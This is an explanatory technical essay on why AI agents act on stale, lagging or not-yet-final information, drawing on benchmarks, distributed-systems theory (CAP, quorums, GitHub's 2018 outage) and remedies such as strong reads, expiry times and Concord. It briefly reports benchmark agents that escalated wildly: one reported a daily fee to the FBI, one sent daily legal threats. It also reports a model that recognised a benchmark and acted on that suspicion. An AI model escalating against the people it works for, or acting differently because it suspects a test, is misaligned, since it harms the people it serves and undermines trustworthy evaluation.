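# How autonomous agents should act on information that may be stale or not yet final

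## What can be wrong with information an agent has just read

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. Agents write code, order goods and move money this way. Each step depends on information the agent read earlier, which can be a bad basis for action even when the tool worked and the model interpreted the result correctly. The source may have held an old value, or the facts may have changed since the agent read it. The information may also describe an event that hasn't happened yet, or one that someone can still undo. Engineers who build databases, payment systems and blockchains have worked on these problems for decades.

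### Orders that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) recorded an early case among agents. In this benchmark, each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and paid a daily fee of $2. It bought stock from wholesalers by email and told a second agent when to move goods from storage into the machine.

A wholesaler's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and a second email followed once the goods were in storage. Agents often acted on the confirmation alone and ordered a restock on the morning of the expected date, when the delivery could still come later. The restock failed because the goods had not arrived.

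The agents' reactions were far out of proportion to the fault. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and then emailed the wholesaler every day with legal threats over goods that had since arrived. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the second email or checking the storage again later. Limited memory does not explain the failures by itself, since the correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.17.

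Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder successor with late deliveries and suppliers that go out of business, though it also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, ends a simulated year with about $15,500 on average, and the best models work at a steady rate throughout. On its *Vending-Bench 2* page, the research group Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

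However, a bank balance cannot show how often a model still mistakes an expected delivery for one that has arrived, because negotiation and the choice of suppliers also affect the balance, as can the model's suspicion that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark, took a supplier's closure for a set-up, placed only small orders and came twelfth.

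In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at individual mistakes. Their agents ran 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, and a daily report listed goods in transit separately from warehouse stock. Four of the five models finished with less than a rule-based program that accounted for outstanding orders when purchasing. On day 170 of one run, the model Kimi K3 requested 49 transfers of products to machines, and the simulator rejected them all because the warehouse held too little of those products. The agent had seen a total of 4,701 units across all products, while another order was still on its way. It then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which is roughly what the agents of 2025 should have done. Shi and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not estimate how common such mistakes are.

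### The agent loop and the snapshot

An early reading can mislead an agent for a long time because the agent's loop keeps resending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and keeps its records, sends the model instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the existing text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user, which can take hundreds of calls.

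A model's context is the text it works from. Codex keeps the old context word for word at the start of the new one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, which makes long sessions cost much less. Where possible, Codex adds even a change of settings as a new message at the end and leaves the outdated message in place.

A tool result is a snapshot. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "immutable perception". An agent that has read a value keeps using it after the source changes, until a fresh read or a notice of the change enters the context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale at a given step if it is still in the context and differs from what a read of the same source would return at that step. In the paper's example, an agent that maintained a shop's code read a setting that gave free shipping to orders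 of 100 or more. An edit the agent did not see then lowered the threshold to 50, and the agent answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. The old threshold was a premise, meaning an observed fact on which the agent's next step depended.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much an unnoticed change can reduce accuracy. They gave agents 40 questions to answer from a set of documents, and changed a relevant passage right after the agent had read it. The agents could have reread the passage, but Claude Sonnet 5 answered only 20 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three models answered all 40 correctly when nothing changed. The test doesn't measure how often such changes happen, because every change was made to a fact that the answer needed.

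### Four conditions and their remedies

A value can already be old when an agent reads it. Large services keep several copies of the same data, called replicas, and one replica may lag behind the others. If a customer changes her delivery address and an agent looks it up a second later on a replica that hasn't received the change, the agent gets the previous address. This observation would not count as stale under the definition that Liu and colleagues use. Many data stores guarantee only eventual consistency, meaning that the replicas will match at some point after changes stop, so reading the same replica again may well return the same old address. The agent has to read from an authoritative source instead.

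A value can also be correct when the agent reads it but change afterwards, as when the last seat on a flight sells while the agent compares hotels. The agent then needs to read the value again, as close to the action as possible. This usually works, but the old value remains in the context beside the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and Gu (2026) found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an earlier value after receiving an update, a failure they call stale binding.

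Sometimes the outcome does not exist yet, as when a parcel is in transit, a bank has not processed a payment, or a computing job is still in a queue. No source has the answer, so a better source does not help, and checking more often only lets the agent notice the outcome sooner once it occurs. The agent has to wait, which leaves it less time to act if there is a deadline.

Finally, the outcome may exist and still be open to reversal. A card payment goes through, the seller ships the goods, and weeks later the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back. The newest entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, can also disappear if a competing branch replaces them. In both cases the agent read the outcome correctly, and checking again at the time would have given the same result. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation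 Over?*, use the term outcome finality for the point at which later events can no longer change a result. In many real systems a small, stated probability of reversal remains, and engineers commonly treat that as final too. Waiting for finality is sensible when it takes minutes. Card disputes can arrive months later, so a seller limits its possible loss instead, for example by shipping cheap goods at once and checking expensive orders more carefully.

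An agent may not be able to tell from one reading which of these conditions it faces. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a benchmark on payment decisions, describes a case in which a merchant submits a card charge and the agent takes over two minutes into the episode. The charge settles at five minutes, but the message reporting the settlement never reaches the payment processor's records. The agent must ship the goods by the ten-minute mark.

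Until the payment settles at minute five, the processor's record reads "submitted" because there is no outcome to report, and the agent can only wait. After minute five the record still reads "submitted" but is now out of date, and an agent that keeps watching it will miss the deadline. The agent can learn the outcome from the bank's feed, which shows the money at minute six, or from a finality check, a query to the authoritative source on whether an outcome exists yet and what it is. From minute five, this check returns "settled". If the agent gives up on the payment and submits it again as a new charge, the customer pays twice.

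### Synchrony

In distributed systems theory, a system is synchronous if there are known upper bounds on how long a message takes to arrive and how long a machine takes to process it. If a message needs at most *d* seconds in each direction and the service needs at most *p* seconds to process it, a client that has received nothing after 2*d* + *p* seconds knows that something has failed and no answer is coming. An asynchronous system has no such bounds. However long the client waits, the answer might still arrive, so the client can't tell a slow answer from a lost one. Past delays help in choosing a timeout, since an answer that normally takes two seconds is probably lost after two minutes. But a timeout doesn't prove that the answer is lost, and it doesn't establish whether the service carried out the request, which matters if the request was to send money.

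Agents usually cannot count on a maximum delay, because they depend on the internet, other companies' services and sometimes delivery drivers, few of which can guarantee one. Sharma makes the same point about payments, where nobody looking from inside a single system can tell a settled fact from a message that has not arrived.

An agent can still easily act as if the bounds existed. It is then making a synchrony assumption, the unstated belief that an answer is current, an accepted request is complete, or nothing changes while the agent thinks. In *Vending-Bench*, the expected delivery date covered a whole day, but the agents acted in the morning as if the day were over. The date is even less reliable in *AutoVend*, where the agent reads in its instructions that the supplier promises delivery in three days but the goods may come earlier or later.

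### Why agents are more exposed than ordinary programs

Ordinary programs encounter all of these conditions too. Meiklejohn worked on replicated databases before he turned to coding agents, and he has seen agents' contexts fill with outdated information because the agents were not notified of changes (*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, 2026). Databases have had remedies for this for decades, but he is unsure how many will work for agents.

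One problem is that information can become outdated while the agent is still working. A database transaction typically lasts milliseconds, as Lyu and colleagues note, while an agent's task takes minutes and occasionally days. The strongest models can be among the slowest. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes per task on average and more than four minutes to produce its first word of output. Information that such an agent reads at the start of a task may be 45 minutes old by the end.

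Agents also search entire code repositories and list every object in a system, often before they know what they need. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent reads *n* files, and each changes independently at an average rate *r*. The chance that at least one changes within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*nrt*). For 200 files that each change once a week on average, and a task of 45 minutes, the chance is about 59 percent. For a database transaction that takes a hundredth of a second and reads five records that change equally often, it is about one in twelve million. Most of the changes will be harmless. Lyu and colleagues give the example of another agent adding a line to a log file, which doesn't affect the plan. But somebody or something has to check which changes matter.

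Tools often discard details that would help an agent judge whether information is current. A web server usually sends a date with each page and often a version tag, and many databases can return a version number with each record, but a tool built for an agent may pass on only the content. In Bolin's sample tool result, the model receives a call identifier and the text of a file, with no time or version.

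*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested how much timestamps help agents. The study used 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to published regulations, and varied the time that passed before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. Without timestamps, the models matched clear human judgements about as well as random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent on a scale where guessing earns 50. Instructions in the prompt made little difference for most models, while further training on the task showed more promise. Even an agent that used timestamps perfectly would need to know what each one measures, because a lagging replica can return an old value in a response that carries the current time.

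## What a read from a replicated store promises

A database that returns an old value from a lagging replica is often working as designed. Its builders chose to answer quickly from a nearby copy instead of waiting for the copies to agree. A store's documentation usually describes how old its answers can be, so whoever sets up an agent's tools can check this before the agent relies on them. Many stores also offer stronger guarantees, but reads then take longer or fail more often. The CAP theorem shows that when the network between copies fails, a store cannot guarantee both up-to-date reads and a response to every request.

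### The CAP theorem

In a talk in 2000, the Berkeley computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. A partition is a network fault that splits machines into groups that cannot exchange messages. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved the conjecture in 2002 after giving each of the three words an exact meaning:

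- Consistency means that all operations behave as if a single machine carried them out one at a time. A read that begins after a write has completed must return the value of that write or of a later one. This property, also known as linearizability, is what engineers usually mean by strong consistency.
- Availability means that every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.
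- Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The CAP theorem states that no algorithm for storing a readable and writable value can guarantee both consistency and availability in every execution on an asynchronous network that may lose messages.

The proof needs only two machines. Suppose A and B both hold a customer's old address, and the network loses every message between them. The customer sends a new address to A. To be available, A must respond, so it confirms the change without receiving anything from B. An agent then requests the address from B, which must also respond. B has received nothing from A, just as if the customer had never moved, so it returns the old address. The agent's read began after the write had completed, so the system is not consistent.

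Even when message delays have a known limit, replica B can't receive a change made at replica A while the network is split, so B may still return an old answer. The limit does let B confine old answers to those periods, because B can request the latest value from A and return its own only if the longest possible wait passes without a reply. Gilbert and Lynch show that without a known limit, no system that always responds can guarantee current answers, even when the network delivers every message.

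### What the theorem leaves out

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) notes that many authors now prefer to say that a system can be both consistent and available until a partition occurs, and only then has to choose. Brewer clarified the theorem in the same way in 2012, according to *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021). People often summarise the theorem as "pick two of three", which suggests instead that every system has to give up one property permanently.

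Availability also has an unusual meaning in the theorem. A machine must respond even when it is cut off from all the others, so a database that sends every write through one primary server counts as unavailable if a single client cannot reach that server, even if everyone else can. But the theorem sets no time limit, so a response after a week would satisfy it. Kleppmann points out that if every partition eventually ends, a system can meet the definitions of both consistency and availability by waiting until then to respond. The proof therefore depends on a partition that never ends, which would make even eventual consistency impossible because the copies could never come to agree. Kleppmann concludes that CAP is a poor guide to designing real systems and proposes looking at delay instead.

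Daniel Abadi's PACELC formulation extends the CAP theorem to cover delay when the network is intact. If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). A replica can wait for the other replicas before it confirms a write or answers a read, or it can respond immediately, at the risk that a read returns an old value.

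Kleppmann collects proofs of how long operations must wait at each level of consistency. If a message takes time *d* to cross the network, strongly consistent reads and writes both take time proportional to *d*. Under causal consistency, a client that sees the effect of a change also sees the change, so it never sees a reply without the original message. Reads and writes then don't have to wait for the network, and Kleppmann reports that no stronger guarantee allows this. A network partition can be treated as a very long delay, so an operation that depends on *d* may take minutes or hours.

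### Guarantees between strong and eventual

Eventual consistency puts no limit on how stale a single read can be. Several guarantees between eventual and strong consistency can keep an agent from making particular mistakes.

A replicated store can guarantee that clients read their own writes, which means that after an agent changes something, its later reads reflect the change. Without this guarantee, an agent that places an order and then looks for it may find nothing and order again.

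Monotonic reads guarantee that once a client has seen one version of a record, it never receives an older one. Without this guarantee, an agent checking on a computing job might see "finished" and then "running", and wrongly infer that somebody restarted the job.

Engineers call these two promises session guarantees because each covers only one client's requests, not what other clients write. *Consistency is the new latency*, a post by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes a case they don't cover. One agent sets a product's stock to 500 units in a database in the eastern United States. A second agent reads a replica in Mumbai that is two seconds behind, gets the old value of zero and stops the sale. Guaranteeing that the first agent could see its own writes wouldn't have helped the second. The example is hypothetical, and AWS sells the databases it recommends as a remedy, but replication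 lag can cause this error in real systems.

Bounded staleness guarantees that a read is at most a set number of seconds or versions behind the latest write by any client. If the bound is five seconds and an agent reads a price at noon, that price was correct at some moment in the five seconds before noon. Gilbert and Lynch defined an early version that applies after a fault. Once the network has gone longer than a time *t* without losing a message, reads must reflect every write completed before that period began.

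### The odds of missing a recent write

Some stores let the client choose how many copies of a record take part in each request. These copies form a quorum. Amazon's Dynamo established the design, and Apache Cassandra is one of its open-source descendants. The store keeps *N* copies of a record, confirms a write after *W* of them have acknowledged it, and answers a read with the newest value among the first *R* responses.

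Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, give the chance that a read misses the latest write if both quorums are random and the write has not spread beyond the first *W* copies:

C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The numerator counts the read quorums made up only of copies that lack the write, and the denominator counts all possible read quorums. With three copies and *W* = *R* = 1, the chance is C(2, 1) / C(3, 1) = 2/3. Raising *W* to 2 lowers the chance to 1/3. Raising *R* to 2 as well makes it zero, because only one copy lacks the write. The chance is zero whenever *R* + *W* is greater than *N*, since the two quorums must share a copy. Overlap alone is still slightly weaker than strong consistency, because while a write is in progress, one read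 may return the new value and the next read the old one.

In practice the risk is usually far below two in three. A Dynamo-style store sends each write to all copies but waits for only the first *W* acknowledgements, so the rest normally receive it soon afterwards. Bailis and colleagues simulated this with delays from production systems. In one system with solid-state disks, a read had a 99.9 percent chance of returning the latest value 1.85 milliseconds after the write completed. Reaching the same chance took 45.5 milliseconds with spinning disks and 202 milliseconds in another company's system. In exchange, that last system responded much faster, with reads and writes together taking 43 milliseconds instead of 230 at the 99.9th percentile.

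A model often takes seconds to choose its next action, which is much longer than these windows, so the copies in a healthy store have nearly always caught up by the time it acts. A read also rarely falls in the window after someone else's change. If a record changes once an hour, a read at a random moment has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of coming within 202 milliseconds after a change. The risk of a stale read is greater when an agent writes a script that updates a record and reads it back immediately, or starts several tool calls at once.

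The case for fast but possibly old answers is also based on a different kind of user than an agent. Bailis and colleagues cite a finding at Amazon that an extra 100 milliseconds of delay reduced sales by 1 percent. That is a good reason to serve shoppers from the nearest copy, but an agent working on a task for 45 minutes can wait an extra tenth of a second to check an account balance.

### A split of 43 seconds at GitHub

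The short windows depend on a healthy network. *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes how maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between the company's US East Coast network hub and its main data centre there at 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018. The connection returned after 43 seconds, but service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

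GitHub sent the writes for each group of databases to a primary server and most reads to replicas. During the split, failover software on the other side formed a majority and made servers on the West Coast the new primaries. The old primaries had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. Once the connection returned, applications began writing to the new primaries and continued for nearly 40 minutes while engineers worked out what had happened. Each coast now had writes that the other lacked, so GitHub could not simply switch back.

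The engineers prioritized protecting the data over keeping the service available. They paused some services and restored databases from backups, which took hours because the backups were several terabytes. In the meantime, applications on the East Coast had to send each write across the country, and many could not handle the delay.

All the primaries were back on the East Coast by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of replicas were still several hours behind, and any request had a good chance of reaching one of them. An agent that read the same bug report twice that morning could have received the current text and then the previous evening's version, with no error message either time.

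Waiting a little longer would not have helped. Shortly before 07:00, GitHub estimated from the replicas' progress that recovery would take two more hours. Then users in Europe and the United States started their working day, the load rose, and the replicas fell further behind. They did not catch up until 16:24. Failures on this scale are rare, but an agent that relies on the usual lag is unprotected when one occurs. It needs to know how old each answer is, or to use a read that fails when the store cannot guarantee a current value.

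### Choosing the read before the agent needs it

Whoever sets up an agent can do most of this work in advance. They can start by listing every source the agent reads, including caches and search indexes, and recording what the documentation guarantees for the exact type of read the tool performs, since one product often offers several types. AWS describes the options for two of its databases, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, has its own rules for cached documents.

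| Source | Weaker read | Stronger read |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Aurora Global Database, read from a distant region | Uses a copy that receives changes with a delay | SESSION waits for the client's own writes to arrive. GLOBAL waits until the copy has caught up to the moment the read began |
| Amazon Keyspaces, with copies in three data-centre zones | LOCAL_ONE is eventually consistent | LOCAL_QUORUM overlaps with every completed write |
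| Document read through the Model Context Protocol | The client may reuse its saved copy for a period set by the server | The client fetches the document again, and the result is as current as the server's own source |

The read options in Keyspaces follow from the quorum formula. Each write waits for a quorum, which is two of the three copies. A read from two copies therefore includes at least one with the latest write, while a read from one copy has a 1/3 chance of missing it until the write reaches the third copy.

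The second step is to identify the facts behind high-stakes actions, such as payments and deletions, and to use strong reads for them. The agent can use weaker reads while it explores or drafts, then repeat the few that matter as strong reads before it acts. In the stock example, the second agent could have searched the Mumbai replica and then used a GLOBAL read before it stopped the sale. SESSION would not have been enough, because a different agent had made the change. Even a strong read misses changes made after it runs.

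The third step is to decide what happens when the store is unreachable. Under the CAP theorem, the tool can either refuse to answer or return a value that may be old. The right choice depends more on the action than on the database. If a customer asks whether a shop sells a certain lamp, yesterday's catalogue with its date is a useful answer. If the agent is about to transfer money, the tool should report that it cannot read the current balance. The team also has to set a timeout. With a short timeout, the agent will refuse or fall back on old values more often when the network is merely slow.

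An agent may receive stale data even if its team never chose to allow it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets a client return an expired copy if an error prevents it from fetching a new one, and does not require the client to tell the model that the copy is expired.

### What a tool's answer should carry

If a value has no date, the agent has to guess how old it is. When a value may matter later, a tool should return four more pieces of information with it.

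The source identifies which system answered and whether it was the primary or a replica. The version number lets software check later whether the record has changed. The as-of time is the latest moment at which the value is known to have been current, which may be much earlier than when the response was sent. The known lag is how far behind the copy was when it answered.

A replica that has lost contact with its primary cannot measure its own lag because it cannot detect which updates it is missing. It can still report an as-of time, which is when it last received an update or a confirmation that there was none. If the reported lag and the as-of time conflict, the as-of time is safer to use.

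The Model Context Protocol supports only part of this. Its current version, dated 28 July 2026, requires two caching fields that McCaffrey (2026) proposed in April. The *ttlMs* field gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat a result as fresh, and *cacheScope* determines whether different users may share a saved copy. Servers must send both fields with lists of tools, prompts and resources, and with the content of a resource, such as a file. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

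The requirement does not cover the results of tool calls, so an agent that looks up a payment or queries a database through a tool gets neither field, even though these are often the readings it acts on.

Where *ttlMs* does apply, it is a hint, and the server may change the data before the time is up. The client starts counting when it receives the response, so any age the value already had is not counted. If a shared gateway holds a result for four minutes and passes it on without reducing its original five-minute lifetime, the client may use the value until it is nine minutes old. An agent may also see an item twice or miss one in a long list, because the list arrives in pages and the data may change between them.

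Other fields help a little. The Model Context Protocol's data format includes an optional *lastModified* annotation, which gives the date a value last changed but not when anyone last checked it. Servers should also attach their name and version to each result, but the documentation for the protocol's Python software describes this identification as unverified and suitable only for display, logging and debugging.

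Tool builders can add the source, version, as-of time and lag themselves, in the structured part of a tool's result. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that this part may now contain any JSON value. It may also have to carry the information that session guarantees need, because the July version removed sessions from the protocol. Any request can now go to any copy of a server, as the announcement of the change explains (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If those copies read from different replicas, an agent's second call may return older data than its first. To prevent this, a server can return a token that records the latest version the agent has seen, and the agent can pass it back as an ordinary argument in its next call. The server then waits for a replica that has reached that version, or reads from the primary.

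The harness is a better place than the model to check this information. Models used timestamps poorly in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, and they differ in how they use other details a server sends. In *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, Wu (2026) studied agents that save the corrections a server suggests after a failed request. The server attached a version number to each table of reference data, and the client deleted a saved correction when the version it depended on changed. This worked without failure across seven models and about 9,400 test episodes, and made responses 15 percent larger. However, the models differed in how often they applied valid corrections. Given identical responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied all of them at the first attempt, while Claude Sonnet 5 applied at most 11 percent because it refused to add fields missing from the original request.

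The experiment also showed why version numbers should track individual rows rather than whole tables. When one row changed and the client deleted every correction that depended on the table, it lost many that were still valid, and five of the seven models no longer succeeded at the first attempt. Deleting only the corrections for the changed rows avoided this. A single version number for a whole database would cause the same problem for an agent's other readings, since any change would make all of them look out of date.

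## Keeping the agent's own view up to date

A strong read guarantees that a value was current when the read began. After that, the agent works from a copy in its context, which gets older while the agent reasons and runs other tools. The copy becomes stale once a new read would return a different value, as with the free-shipping threshold in Liu and colleagues' shop example.

Software can repair this by replacing the copy with the current value or by removing the copy from the context. Either way, something must first detect that the copy differs from the current value, which the model can't do from its context alone.

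### How fast a reading ages

The chance that at least one of *n* independent facts has changed within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*nrt*), where *r* is the average rate at which each fact changes. If a fact changes once an hour on average, there is an 8 percent chance that it will change while the agent thinks for five minutes. For a plan that depends on twenty such facts, the chance that at least one will change in that time is 1 − e^(−20/12), or 81 percent.

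By the same formula, an agent that wants to keep the chance of a change below *p* must act within −ln(1 − *p*)/(*nr*) of the read. If *p* is 1 percent and the agent relies on one fact that changes once an hour on average, it has 36 seconds. With twenty such facts it has under two seconds, less time than many models need for a single step.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, split the age of a copy into the time before the decision and the time between the decision and the action. Suppose an agent reads a fact that changes once an hour on average, decides five minutes later and acts half an hour after that. The probability that the fact still holds when the agent acts is e^(−35/60), or 56 percent. A fresh read at the moment of decision would raise this only to 61 percent. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling, and only information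 that arrives after the decision can raise the probability above it.

Facts do not change at a constant rate. Prices move during trading hours, and a programmer may edit ten files in one afternoon and none the next day. If twenty files tend to change together, the chance that at least one has changed is lower than the formula predicts, but when one is out of date, many others probably are too. A team can use a source's change history to estimate separate rates for busy and quiet periods.

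### Whether models notice that time has passed

People make a rough version of this calculation without thinking. They check a train's delay again after ten minutes but do not look up the radius of the Earth twice. Cheng and colleagues, who found that timestamps helped models little, tested for both over-reliance, which is answering from an old tool result that needs refreshing, and under-reliance, which is repeating a call for information that has almost certainly not changed.

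Each conversation came in three versions that differed only in the pause before the last question. For a stock market order book, the pauses averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For published regulations, they averaged three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged each version, and the test includes only the 3,016 cases in which they clearly agreed.

The 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, called tools more by fixed habit than in response to how much time had passed. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool in nearly every case, while OpenAI and Qwen models mostly relied on the information they already had. When given timestamps, most models made more calls where people wanted one, as they should have, but also where people did not. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when similar amounts of time had passed, which suggests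 that they treated the number of messages as a sign that their information was old.

Most models did not improve when the researchers wrote the elapsed time into the message, and the few that did gained at most four points, so difficulty with subtracting dates does not explain the problem. A timestamp appeared in the written reasoning of Qwen3 models in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Detailed rules with examples in the prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably. Further training produced large gains in all five small models the researchers tried, including in settings absent from the training data.

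Newer models do check the time, but some then answer without taking it into account. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, a user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May, with notes on fasting beforehand. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The check-up date has passed, and nothing on record shows whether the user attended.

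Four of the models showed their reasoning, and they called a clock tool in 157 of 168 cases when the request gave no date. Yet in 42 of 92 cases where a model had checked the clock after the appointment date, it still treated the appointment as upcoming. Across several versions of the test, the models noted in their reasoning that the date had passed in 342 of 346 cases, but in 116 of these they told the user to prepare anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 cases, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 84.

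Putting the current date in the request reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Stating that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123, but may have encouraged a different mistake: about half of the answers then contained words suggesting that the appointment had taken place. That count comes from a keyword search that also picks up cautious wording, but the risk remains. A past date does not show that the appointment took place, so the agent still has to ask the user or check with the clinic.

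### Links and tokens that expire

Some tool results stop working at a fixed time. For example, a temporary download link from a cloud storage service may expire while the agent does other work. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has 33 tasks built around such links, login tokens and limits on how often a client may call a service. The agent must use a token before it expires and, in most of the tasks, copy it exactly. A simulated clock makes the deadlines repeatable, and a program checks the server's log instead of relying on the agent's own account.

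None of the 38 models succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 77 of 99, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74. Newer models have appeared since. The scores count copying errors as well as missed deadlines, so they do not measure timing alone. Scores did not always rise between versions, as GPT-5 succeeded in 70 attempts and GPT-5.1 in only 48. In a task that required waiting for a rate limit to reset, GPT-4o earned an average reward of 0.80 and GPT-5 earned zero, because more capable models retried too aggressively.

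Wang and colleagues found that telling a model what it did wrong helped little. When GPT-5.1 repeated 42 of its failed attempts, it succeeded in 6 without a hint and in 8 with a hint that named the original error. The hint helped mainly with copying errors, because telling a model that it waited too long does not tell it what to do next. For timing errors, the researchers suggest machine-readable expiry times and a layer between the agent and the service that enforces waiting periods.

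### Reading again and setting expiry times

The simplest remedy for an ageing context is to repeat the important reads just before acting. The agent lists the premises of the planned action, and the harness repeats the calls that produced them in parallel, so that the first result does not age before the last arrives. If a premise has changed, the agent plans again. With twenty facts that each change about once an hour, and five seconds between the new reads and the action, the chance that at least one fact is out of date falls from 81 percent to just under 3 percent. To remove the remaining risk, the agent needs a guard, which is a condition that the service checks at the moment of the write.

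Repeating every read before every step would be slow and expensive, so the harness can give each result an expiry time. This time may come from the source, as with a token, or from the ageing formula and a tolerable risk. When a result expires, the harness repeats the read or blocks actions that depend on it. For tokens, the harness should also compare the remaining lifetime with the time the agent will probably need, and renew the token early if the margin is small.

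Code should make these comparisons. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose actions when caches expire, jobs finish and quotas reset. The model chose correctly in 98.9 percent of cases when its prompt included the elapsed time, but an error rate of about 1 percent is high for comparing two numbers. *ChronoState* recommends ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable.

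The harness should then pass the model a conclusion, such as "this price has expired", and not just a pair of timestamps. This fits both experiments on elapsed time. The message "2 minutes passed" barely helped the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, perhaps because they still had to judge how quickly the information goes out of date. Models given the note that Su and colleagues supplied didn't have to make that judgment.

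An expiry time for a price or a file is only an estimate. Either may change one second after the agent reads it, or stay the same for weeks while the agent keeps fetching it.

### Change notices

A source can instead notify the harness when something changes. Notifications avoid repeated reads of facts that rarely change, and they can reach the agent much sooner than the next scheduled check. The harness then has to work out which of the agent's plans the change affects.

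Merimi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a dinner plan. At 13:05 an assistant picks a restaurant for 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces that a substation will shut down from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice mentions neither the restaurant nor the district, so a search for either name would not find it.

One experiment compared several ways of matching notices to plans on 128 invented decisions, half of which the news should have changed. Matching notices against the text of the decision found 62 percent of those that mattered. Also matching them against every background fact the assistant had looked up found all of them, but delivered 89 of 96 irrelevant notices planted as traps. The best compromise was to have a model write a short list of events that would spoil the plan when the decision was made. Matching against this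 list found 92 percent of the important notices and delivered 20 of the traps.

Once an important notice arrived, the models changed their decision in at least 90 percent of cases. Weaker models also changed plans they should have kept. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan whose activity would begin after the reported disruption ended, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all. In another test, adding code that discarded notices of disruptions starting too late to matter raised Qwen3-235B's correct decisions from 64 to 69 out of 75, but a difference this small could be chance.

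A notice can also arrive late or get lost, so an agent that has received none cannot conclude that nothing has changed. Expiry times therefore remain useful as a backup. Agents that edit the same data at the same time also need notices from each other, which creates further coordination problems.

### Context linked to its sources

A notice leaves the outdated text where it was, and the model has to give the correction more weight than the original. Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built, changes the context itself. It works in three steps:

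1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord registers it as a block and records its source, its version and which part of the source the agent read.
2. When the source changes, Concord looks up every block that came from it. A change to a file makes a block invalid only if it overlaps with the lines that the agent read.
3. Concord then repairs the invalid block. After a small edit, it writes the new text over the old. After a larger one, it withholds the block from the model and requires the agent to read the source again.

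Concord uses separate adapters to connect to a particular harness and a particular type of source. The implementation built for the experiment handles local files and identifies each file's version by a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents.

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on the same 40 questions they had used to measure the effect of unnoticed changes. Before each run, the test software replaced a needed sentence with a false one, then restored the true sentence as soon as the agent had read the false one. The table shows the number of correct answers and the total tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each remedy.

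| Remedy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (590,000 tokens) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Display of the old and new text | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |

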